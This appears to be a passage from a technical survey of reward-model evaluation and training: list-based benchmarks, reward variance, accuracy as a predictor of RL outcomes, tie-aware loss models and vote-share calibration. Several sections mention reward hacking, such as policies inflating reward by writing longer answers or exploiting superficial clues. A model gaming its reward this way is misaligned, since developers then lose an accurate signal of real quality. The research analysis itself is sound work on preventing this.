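*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different kind of test. Each item has one winning answer and a list of losing ones, and a reward model must score the winner above all of them. The model fails the item if it scores even one loser too high, just as one overrated output can spoil a best-of-N selection.

Testing on lists separates reward models that have similar accuracy on pairs. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge got 66.1% of pairs right and the scalar model InternLM2-20B got 67.0%. On the lists, Gemini passed 29.9% of items and InternLM2 passed 49.9%. Part of Gemini's drop may come from neutral verdicts. Zhou and colleagues say that models prompted to act as judges sometimes give these verdicts on harmful requests.

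To see which test is more useful, the team had scalar reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from three other benchmarks, then scored the picks. Results on lists generally predicted these scores better than results on pairs did, and RewardBench predicted them poorly. This is a good reason to use lists when choosing a reward model for best-of-N selection, although lists had a natural advantage because the outcome was also a best-of-N selection. The team did not try reinforcement learning, so the results provide little evidence about it. The labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

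### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail without making a single mistake. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's average score for that prompt:

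$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. When the variance of the scores is low, most outputs score close to the average, so the updates are small. Razin and colleagues show that the minimum training time for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer.

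Suppose a policy writes three poems about the goldfish with equal probability and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the outputs on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| Output | Policy's probability | True quality | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem 1 | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Poem 2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| Poem 3 | 1/3 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | about 0 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

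Model P ranks all six pairs correctly. Model Q wrongly ranks Poem 3 above Poem 2, so its accuracy is 83%. But nearly all of Model P's scale separates poems from gibberish, which the policy doesn't write. Model P's reward variance is 0.00027, compared with 0.14 for Model Q.

In the simplest form of policy training, one update multiplies each output's probability by e raised to the step size × its probability × (its score − the average score), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With a step size of 3, the results are:

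| After one update | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Poem 1 | 34.0% | 51.1% |
| Probability of Poem 2 | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Probability of Poem 3 | 32.7% | 28.1% |
| Average true quality (0.5 before) | 0.507 | 0.615 |

Training with Model Q, the less accurate model, improves the policy about 17 times as much as training with Model P. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy would make the difference permanent. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the best policy under Model P favours Poem 1 over Poem 3 by odds of only 1.5 to 1, compared with about 400 to 1 under Model Q.

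Stretching Model P's scores would solve its problem, because its tiny gaps are all in the right direction. GRPO, a widely used training method, does this automatically by dividing the rewards for each prompt by their spread. In a real reward model, however, stretching tiny gaps would also stretch errors of about the same size. Stretching can't help at all if the scores are equal, as happens when a judge gives every output the same whole number. This is one argument for using expected scores as rewards.

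Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs generated by the policy and pairs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth from ArmoRM itself by keeping its ranking but moving its scores closer together. The table gives each model's reward variance after all the models' scores were put on a common scale.

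| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model had perfect accuracy but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

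The negative figures need careful interpretation because the squeezed model, which is artificial, lowers them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy on the dataset's outputs ranks them in almost the reverse order. A developer who tested these five on the dataset alone would have picked the model trained on no policy pairs, which had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's outputs.

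High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's reward the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. No single reward model was best for every policy. Accuracy also matters more the longer training goes on, since inaccurate models are usually easier to exploit. The argument doesn't apply to best-of-N selection, because Model P would always pick the best poem.

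### Tests from 2026

The studies above used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer tests mostly confirm that accuracy is a weak guide for reinforcement learning. The largest, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Wen and colleagues probably got a higher figure, 0.61, because their reward models differed only in label noise, while these 13 were chosen to cover a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2.

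Shang and colleagues explain the low correlation by noting that some errors do no harm. If a reward model misranks two outputs but scores both below the policy's average, training will generally discourage both. An error can even help. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest get −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push on each output is its probability times its distance from the average, so the push on the mediocre output is almost 18 times as strong as the push on the best one. The policy may then favor the mediocre output for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 would lead the policy directly to the best one.

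The team therefore tried a version of accuracy that does not count a mistake if every dispreferred output scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but it too stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to outputs the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two judge models that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies were within a percentage point on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them). When the researchers used each judge to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lian and colleagues likewise found that video reward models with nearly equal accuracy gave different training results.

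Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct verdicts given for bad reasons, such as preferring a kind answer because it has bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On the benchmark just mentioned, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, against 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across seven judges, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

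That contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Two of the six had also been trained to give reasons similar to the reference reasons. Checking reasons looks worthwhile, mainly for spotting the occasional judge that will fail badly, but the evidence that it is generally better than checking accuracy is weak.

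*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar pattern in reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Higher RewardBench scores generally went with better results, but did not always produce a better policy, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

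### Where accuracy is a useful guide

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Correlation of accuracy with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best of 1,280 | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | about 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
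| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The studies use different kinds of correlation and different outcomes, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. Overall, though, accuracy predicted outcomes less well in the last three rows, where training changed the model's outputs, than in the first three, where the reward model only had to choose among outputs of a fixed model.

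A high correlation is also easier to get when the reward models vary widely in quality, as did the 113 that Malik and colleagues tested on best-of-16 selection. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low scores on RewardBench 2 roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that suited the policy produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved, even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they came from a different base model than the policy or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

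Testing on the wrong pairs plausibly explains many, but not all, of the cases where accuracy fails to predict training results. Frick and colleagues found a good correlation between accuracy and training results with real human votes, but a negative one with RewardBench. The accuracy rankings of Razin and colleagues' five ordinary reward models differed greatly between the policy's outputs and the dataset's. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also reports a strong correlation with training results for a benchmark that tests six aspects of preference separately. But Shang and colleagues still found a weak link when they measured accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Accuracy also wouldn't show, on any set of pairs, that Model P's score gaps are in the right direction but too small to learn from.

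Accuracy is therefore best used to rule out bad reward models, and choosing among the rest requires other evidence. A developer can measure accuracy on the policy's own answers to the training prompts, check how widely the scores for each prompt vary, and compare short training runs. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard to a model from the same family as the policy, rather than simply downloading the top model.

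## Training reward models on ties

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner, so developers who collect ties can discard them, label them 0.5, or switch to a model that also predicts ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) cites two such models, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). Training on ties mostly makes a reward model better at recognising them and has little effect on its accuracy on decided pairs. There is less evidence about the policies trained with these reward models, and the clearest gain comes from a project that used only ties between good outputs.

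### What each treatment does to the gap

Suppose an annotator calls the two goldfish poems equal, but the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. If the developers discard the pair, it adds nothing to the loss, and the gap stays at 1.0 unless training on other pairs changes it.

With a label of 0.5, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta r).$$

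With a tie labelled as ½, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Its slope is σ(Δr) − ½, where Δr is the gap between the scores, so the gradient that shrinks the gap has a size of 0.23 at a gap of 1.0 and never exceeds 0.5. The label treats a tie as if half of all annotators would choose each response. The model therefore can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one that splits annotators evenly, and it gives no probability for a tie.

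The Rao–Kupper model does give one. It follows from assuming that an annotator perceives the difference between two outputs with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than ln θ. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probabilities are

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}} = \sigma(\Delta r - \ln\theta), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\Delta r - \ln\theta),$$

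$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5 for VideoReward. At a gap of 0, a tie then has a probability of 0.67 and each win 0.17. At a gap of 2, the probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.38 for a tie and 0.03 for B. A tie is the likeliest outcome as long as the gap is below

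$$\ln\frac{\theta^2-2}{\theta},$$

which is about 1.53 for θ = 5. The model thus comes with its own tie threshold, whereas tie calibration has to search for one after training. This works only if θ is above 2. The tie probability at a gap of 0 is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so with θ at 2 or less, a tie is never likelier than both wins.

Davidson's model adds a third term to the Bradley–Terry denominator:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+\nu\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}}.$$

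The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 4 gives the same tie probability at a gap of 0 as θ = 5 does in the Rao–Kupper model. In both models, the loss for a tied pair is −log P(tie), which is lowest at a gap of 0. Its slope is P(A) − P(B) under Rao–Kupper and half that under Davidson. The table shows how strongly each loss pulls the scores of a tied pair together.

| Reward gap | Tie probability, Rao–Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson | Pull, 0.5 label | Pull, Rao–Kupper | Pull, Davidson |
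|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

Under Davidson's model, ties are still fairly common between outputs that are quite different in quality, so a tie is weaker evidence that the scores should be equal. Which model fits better depends on how annotators use the tie button.

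The two models also treat decided pairs differently. Under Davidson, the odds of A over B are e^{Δr}, as in Bradley–Terry. Under Rao–Kupper, the loss for a pair that A won is −log σ(Δr − ln θ), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin of ln θ = 1.61 subtracted from the gap. At a gap of 1.0, the gradient of this loss with respect to Δr has magnitude 0.65, compared with 0.27 for Bradley–Terry. An experiment that replaces Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper therefore changes training on decided pairs as well as adding ties.

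### How ignoring ties distorts the gap

Many datasets contain no ties because the annotators had to pick a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if people's preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model but annotators choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. A Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited data of this kind learns the gap

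$$\Delta \hat r = \Delta r + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta r}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to the true gap, so the learned gap is too small. The error can't exceed ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.96 for θ = 5.

Discarding ties has the opposite effect if the Rao–Kupper model is correct. With θ = 5 and a true gap of 2, annotators who state a preference choose A about 23 times as often as B, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on their votes learns a gap of 3.12. If Davidson's model is correct, discarding ties doesn't distort the gaps, because the odds among the remaining votes follow Bradley–Terry. The table shows the learned gaps under Rao–Kupper with the same θ.

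| True gap | Learned gap, random choice on ties | Learned gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 5.53 |

Neither distortion changes which output scores higher, so pairwise accuracy can't detect them. Both still matter for a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Adjusting the penalty weight β would only partly correct them, because small score gaps change by a larger factor than big ones.

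The result for forced choices depends heavily on the assumption that annotators guess at random when they would have called a tie. If they instead pick whichever output looks slightly better, the reasoning behind the Rao–Kupper model implies that the probability of choosing A is exactly σ(Δr), so the Bradley–Terry model learns the right reward gap. Real annotators probably guess in some of these cases and pick the slightly better output in others.

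### Tests on text

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no dataset with ties marked by people, which they name as the main limitation of their work. They argue that HH-RLHF contains many hidden ties, since ten reward models trained on it in an earlier study gave the two responses in many pairs an average reward gap near zero. In one such pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask nearly the same question about what kind of running or programme the user wants. This pair is a convincing example of a tie, but a small average gap can also come from uncertainty in the models.

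The first experiment used simulated preferences with known true scores. The model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss estimated the gaps between these scores more accurately than the Bradley–Terry model, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average, and its advantage grew with θ. Since the simulated preferences followed the Rao–Kupper model, this result mainly confirms the theory.

The second experiment trained language models on HH-RLHF's original labels, using DPO with a correction for the bias. For a 160-million-parameter model, the correction raised accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. The theory doesn't explain this gain, because the correction changes the size of a gap but never its sign. The gain must have come from how training proceeded, or from chance. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, judge models preferred the corrected version's responses in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided.

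In the third experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu used two large language models to find ties among HH-RLHF's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553, about four times as many. They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures of tied and decided pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once with a Rao–Kupper version, and used each large model to judge the models trained on the other's labels. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties grew, and it won well over half the comparisons when every training pair was a tie.

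That last result is weaker evidence for the value of ties than it seems. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every reward gap is zero. The tie loss has no slope there, so a policy trained only on ties should not change. Ordinary DPO learned to prefer the dataset's original winner in each of these nearly equal pairs. The comparison was therefore between an essentially untrained model and one trained on arbitrary choices. This is good evidence against forcing a winner on tied pairs, but discarding the ties would also have left the policy unchanged. In a mixed dataset, ties start to affect training once decided pairs have changed the policy, and they then limit how far the rewards of two equally good responses move apart.

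### VideoReward's human ties

Video researchers have much larger datasets of human ties. For VideoReward, Liu and colleagues used 12 video generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, then grouped them into 182,000 triplets of a prompt and two videos. Annotators answered "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. Three people judged each triplet, and a reviewer settled disagreements. The same annotators scored each video from 1 to 5, and could sometimes see a difference between two videos they had scored equally, so equal scores are weaker evidence of a tie than a "tie" answer in a direct comparison.

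The team trained a Bradley–Terry model and a Rao–Kupper model under identical settings and plotted their reward gaps on validation pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, many pairs that humans had labeled as ties had gaps as large as those of decided pairs. The Rao–Kupper model's gaps were concentrated near zero for ties but remained large for decided pairs.

The table compares the two models' accuracy, in percent, on the team's benchmark. "With ties" means three-way accuracy after tie calibration, and the last column gives the same measure for random scores.

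| Judgement | Bradley–Terry, without ties | Rao–Kupper, without ties | Bradley–Terry, with ties | Rao–Kupper, with ties | Random scores, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 77.10 | 76.31 | 52.33 | 60.52 | 47.42 |
| Motion quality | 73.50 | 72.40 | 59.43 | 64.64 | 59.07 |
| Match with the prompt | 71.62 | 72.12 | 53.06 | 53.55 | 37.25 |
| Overall preference | 72.58 | 73.39 | 61.22 | 61.50 | 41.86 |

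Accuracy on decided pairs changes by about a point in either direction. The gains are on visual and motion quality, where roughly half or more of the pairs are human ties. On motion, the Bradley–Terry model ranks 73.5% of decided pairs correctly, but it is hardly better than random scores once ties count, because the size of its score gap is almost useless for predicting whether people see any difference. Calibration gives each model its best threshold, so the Rao–Kupper model's advantage can't come simply from wider gaps, and it must be better at separating ties from decided pairs.

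*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains with another video reward model. On VideoReward's benchmark, replacing Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper (again with θ = 5) raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.2% with ties and from 85.9% to 86.6% without. On GenAI-Bench, which contains older videos, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.9% with ties and from 76.7% to 78.4% without.

Their ties are less direct. Annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on three qualities, and the researchers called a pair a tie if the weighted totals differed by no more than one point. A video that matches the prompt better but has worse motion can therefore tie with the other video. This is reasonable for training a single overall score, but it would be a mistake for training a separate motion score.

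Training on ties doesn't stop the gaps of decided pairs from growing. Cheng and colleagues included easy pairs, such as real footage against generated video, and found that the model could widen those gaps by relying on superficial clues, so they capped the gaps of easy pairs at the running average for harder ones. Without the cap, accuracy with ties fell from 72.2% to 62.2%, a far larger effect than that of the tie loss. The VideoReward team also warns that its model, though trained on ties, may still be open to reward hacking.

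### Ties between good outputs

Lian and colleagues tested how ties affect a policy. They argue that training a reward model with a Bradley–Terry loss on only decided pairs does not limit how much the scores of good outputs can differ. If some good videos share a superficial feature, the reward model may score them far above other good videos, which makes reward hacking more likely.

Their remedy uses the pass/fail labels described earlier. Two videos that both passed form a tie with a label of 0.5, and a video that passed beats one that failed. The two videos in a pair may come from different prompts, which made no noticeable difference to accuracy. The training set had 350,000 decided pairs and 150,000 ties. The researchers then used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo with a version of GRPO. They measured the results with VBench-2.0's score for how realistic people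 look and VideoReward's motion score.

| Reward model's loss | Ties in the training data | Reward model accuracy | VBench-2.0 score | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training of the generator | – | – | 0.8426 | −0.0980 |
| Bradley–Terry | None | 77.63% | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Bradley–Terry with 0.5 labels | Both passed | 78.27% | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |
| Rao–Kupper | Both passed or both failed | 77.78% | 0.8700 | 0.0690 |

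Adding ties between good videos raised the reward model's accuracy by only 0.6 points but more than doubled the generator's improvement on VBench-2.0. Adding ties also gave a better result in a second comparison, which used a different way of reading the score from the reward model (0.8861 against 0.8666). This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the results have no error bars. In the main comparison, most of the gain came from the score for keeping a person's identity consistent through the video, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860. The anatomy score barely changed, even though the reward model had been trained to detect deformities.

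GRPO helps to explain how such a small change in accuracy could matter. Training encourages each output according to its advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward lies above the average for its group (the outputs for the same prompt). Suppose a group contains three good videos and one bad one:

| Reward model | Scores of the good videos | Score of the bad video | Advantages of the good videos | Advantage of the bad video |
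|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without ties | 6.0, 3.0, 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.31, 0.26, −0.09 | −1.49 |
| Trained with ties | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | −2.0 | 0.67, 0.58, 0.48 | −1.73 |

With a reward model trained without ties, training strongly encourages one of the three good videos and slightly discourages another, whereas with one trained on ties, it encourages all three about equally. In Lian and colleagues' own runs, the top-ranked videos likewise had smaller advantages when the reward model had been trained with ties.

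This protection disappears if every output in a group is good. Scores of 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 have a small standard deviation, and GRPO divides by it, which produces advantages from 1.34 to −1.34. A generator that rarely fails would then learn from tiny differences that the reward model had learned to treat as unimportant. Developers could avoid this by skipping groups with very little spread, or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

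### Accuracy and the margin

In another experiment, Lian and colleagues kept the ties but added a cross-entropy penalty, which trains the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail. The margin is the average gap between passing and failing videos.

| Reward model's loss | Accuracy | Margin | VBench-2.0 score | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with ties | 78.48% | 3.72 | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |
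| The same with a cross-entropy penalty | 78.32% | 2.97 | 0.8826 | 0.1154 |
| Cross-entropy only | 75.99% | 1.75 | – | – |

The penalty left accuracy almost unchanged but shrank the margin by a fifth, and the generator improved less. (The accuracy of the tie-trained model is also slightly higher here than the 78.27% in the earlier comparison, which suggests that differences of 0.2 points mean little.)

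Lian and colleagues blame the smaller margin. They think the penalty turns the reward model into a classifier whose scores no longer capture subtle differences between a generator's outputs. But GRPO divides out the scale of the scores, so shrinking every gap by a fifth would have had no effect. The penalty must also have changed the relative sizes of the gaps or the model's errors. The average margin measures neither, so a large margin is not a reliable goal in itself.

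### When "both bad" is not equality

The Rao–Kupper model in the first comparison did worse than the model with 0.5 labels. Its generator scored about the same as the Bradley–Terry one on VBench-2.0 and lower on motion. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the extra 150,000 ties between videos that had both failed. Nobody compared the videos in these pairs, so they may not be equally bad. One may have failed because of a slightly bent finger and the other because a face melts halfway through. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the loss as well as the data. Separating the two effects would require training a Rao–Kupper model without the failed pairs or a 0.5-label model with them.

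Two videos can also pass the same check and still differ in quality. Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether any difference in quality between two videos that both pass is negligible. For "no visible deformity", it probably is, because a video can hardly do better than having no deformities. For "beautiful enough", it isn't, because one of two acceptable videos may be far more beautiful than the other.

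False ties between bad outputs are likely to do more harm than false ties between good ones. Early in training, a weak policy may produce mostly failures, and it can improve only if the reward model scores the milder failures higher. A false tie between two good outputs only removes the training signal for further improvement.

Two failures can be equal. Hariri and colleagues compare language models on competition maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, and count a tie when both models solve a problem or both fail. If only correctness matters, two wrong answers are equally bad. Annotators can also establish a tie between bad outputs by comparing them directly, as VideoReward's annotators do when they call two poor videos equal. Chatbot Arena's "both bad" votes are more ambiguous. The visitor has seen both responses, but the vote records only that neither was good enough,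 so it shouldn't automatically become a 0.5 label.

A small experiment in another field found no consistent benefit from labelling ties 0.5. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used preferences to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. A program compared pairs of predictions in three simple puzzles and preferred the one closer to the truth, or recorded a tie if both were equally far off. The experiment compared discarding ties with labelling them 0.5, using 10,000 preference labels and five runs per condition. The table gives the prediction error, where lower is better.

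| Puzzle | Choice of pairs | Ties discarded | Ties labelled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Random | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | Most uncertain | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Random | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | Most uncertain | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Random | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | Most uncertain | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Most of the differences are within the margin of error. The ties in this experiment provided little training signal. Two perfect predictions were identical, so the model always gave them equal scores. Only ties between equally wrong predictions could affect training, and a 0.5 label doesn't train the model to make both unlikely. The experiment also used no human labels or reward model, so it is weak evidence about ties between good outputs.

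Developers can use the information that two outputs are bad without treating them as equal. Lian and colleagues do this by pairing each failed video with videos that passed. The reward model then learns to rank two failed videos below the good ones, and how it orders the two depends on what it learns from other pairs. Cheng and colleagues instead discard a pair unless at least one of its videos is acceptable on all three qualities, which avoids false ties but loses the ratings.

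## Using vote shares to test and train reward models

Just as a label of 0.5 can record a tie, other values between 0 and 1 can record a divided vote. If seven out of ten annotators prefer poem A, developers can use 0.7 as the target, both to test a reward model's probabilities and to train it. Vote shares affect the size of the reward gaps much more than they affect which output scores higher. Most of the evidence comes from classification, where a model sorts items into categories, and only a few studies have tested vote shares on preference data.

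### Scoring probabilities instead of winners

A reward gap implies a probability *q* = σ(Δr) that a person will choose A. Two common measures compare this probability with an actual vote *y*, which is 1 for A and 0 for B:

$$\text{log loss} = -y\log q - (1-y)\log(1-q), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (q-y)^2.$$

Lower is better for both, and evaluators average them over all votes. Here are the averages for a pair on which 70% of people prefer A:

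| Predicted probability of A | Accuracy on single votes | Log loss | Brier score | Log loss if the majority label is the only vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.210 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 1.39 | 0.294 | 0.01 |

Predictions of 0.7 and 0.99 both favour A, so they have the same accuracy. But the log loss for 0.99 is more than twice that for 0.7, and even higher than for 0.5, which expresses no preference. Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best average score by predicting the true share, not by exaggerating its confidence or hedging.

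This holds only if the votes in the test are representative. In the last column, where the evaluator replaced the ten votes with a single majority label, 0.99 looks far better than 0.7. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the same effect with a small artificial dataset in which one cluster of points has a 70:30 split. When they adjusted a classifier's confidence to fit majority labels, its calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its calibration error against labels drawn from the true split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

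Calibration error groups predictions of similar size into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with what people chose:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\bar q_m - \bar y_m\,\big|,$$

where n_m is the number of votes in bin *m*, and q̄_m and ȳ_m are the average prediction and the share of votes that went the predicted way. If a reward model predicts about 0.9 for a group of pairs, but only 75% of the votes go to the output it favours, that bin has an error of 0.15.

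A model can have no calibration error and still be uninformative. In the earlier test set, where half the pairs split 90:10 and half 60:40, a model that predicts 0.75 for the majority's choice on every pair is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.1875, compared with 0.165 for a model that predicts 0.9 on the 90:10 pairs and 0.6 on the 60:40 pairs. The difference, called resolution, measures how well a model separates one-sided pairs from contested ones. Calibration error should therefore accompany a proper scoring rule.

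### The training loss and its optimum

For training, let *p* be the share of annotators who prefer A. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta r) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta r) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big),$$

and its slope simplifies to

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta r} = \sigma(\Delta r) - p.$$

The slope is zero when the model's probability equals the share, which gives

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

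The slope increases with the gap, so this is the only minimum. For *p* = 0.7, it lies at a gap of 0.85. If only the majority label is used, *p* is 1 and the slope is σ(Δr) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so the loss has no finite minimum. In practice, the gap stays finite because the model must also fit other pairs and training stops.

If a policy is trained with a penalty of weight β for moving away from its starting point, the optimal gap multiplies its odds of writing A over B by (p/(1 − p))^{1/β}. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write either poem. With β at 1, it would end up writing A 70% of the time for a 70:30 pair. With β at 0.5, the odds would be about 5.4 to 1 for a 70:30 pair and 81 to 1 for a 90:10 pair. If the reward model had instead learned a gap of 4.6 for the 70:30 pair, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, the odds at the same β would be about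 9,800 to 1.

### Individual votes give the same signal

Developers can also leave the votes separate and train on seven copies of the pair labelled A and three labelled B. The slope is σ(Δr) − 1 for each A vote and σ(Δr) for each B vote, so the average over the ten is σ(Δr) − 0.7, exactly the slope for a soft label of 0.7. If training draws one of the ten votes at random at each step, single steps vary more, but the average step is the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this for any number of categories in *Same Target, Different Basins*.

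Hard labels can also preserve information about how annotators split, so "soft against hard labels" is a misleading way to describe the choice. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, a model can still learn that pairs of a certain kind split about 70:30, because about 30% of those labels will favor the less popular response. Majority voting exaggerates the split. Adding voters makes the label match the majority preference more reliably, but it also makes the learned reward gap less accurate. For a 70:30 pair, the majority chooses A 78.4% of the time with three voters and 83.7% with five. A Bradley–Terry model trained on many such pairs would learn gaps of 1.29 and 1.64, instead of the 0.85 that matches a 70:30 split.

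Training on separate votes gives a pair with five votes more weight than a pair with three, while training on vote shares weights them equally. Developers who use separate votes can avoid the unequal weighting by dividing each vote's loss by the number of votes on its pair.

### The noise in a small share

Most preference datasets have too few votes to measure a share well. For *n* voters the standard error is

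$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

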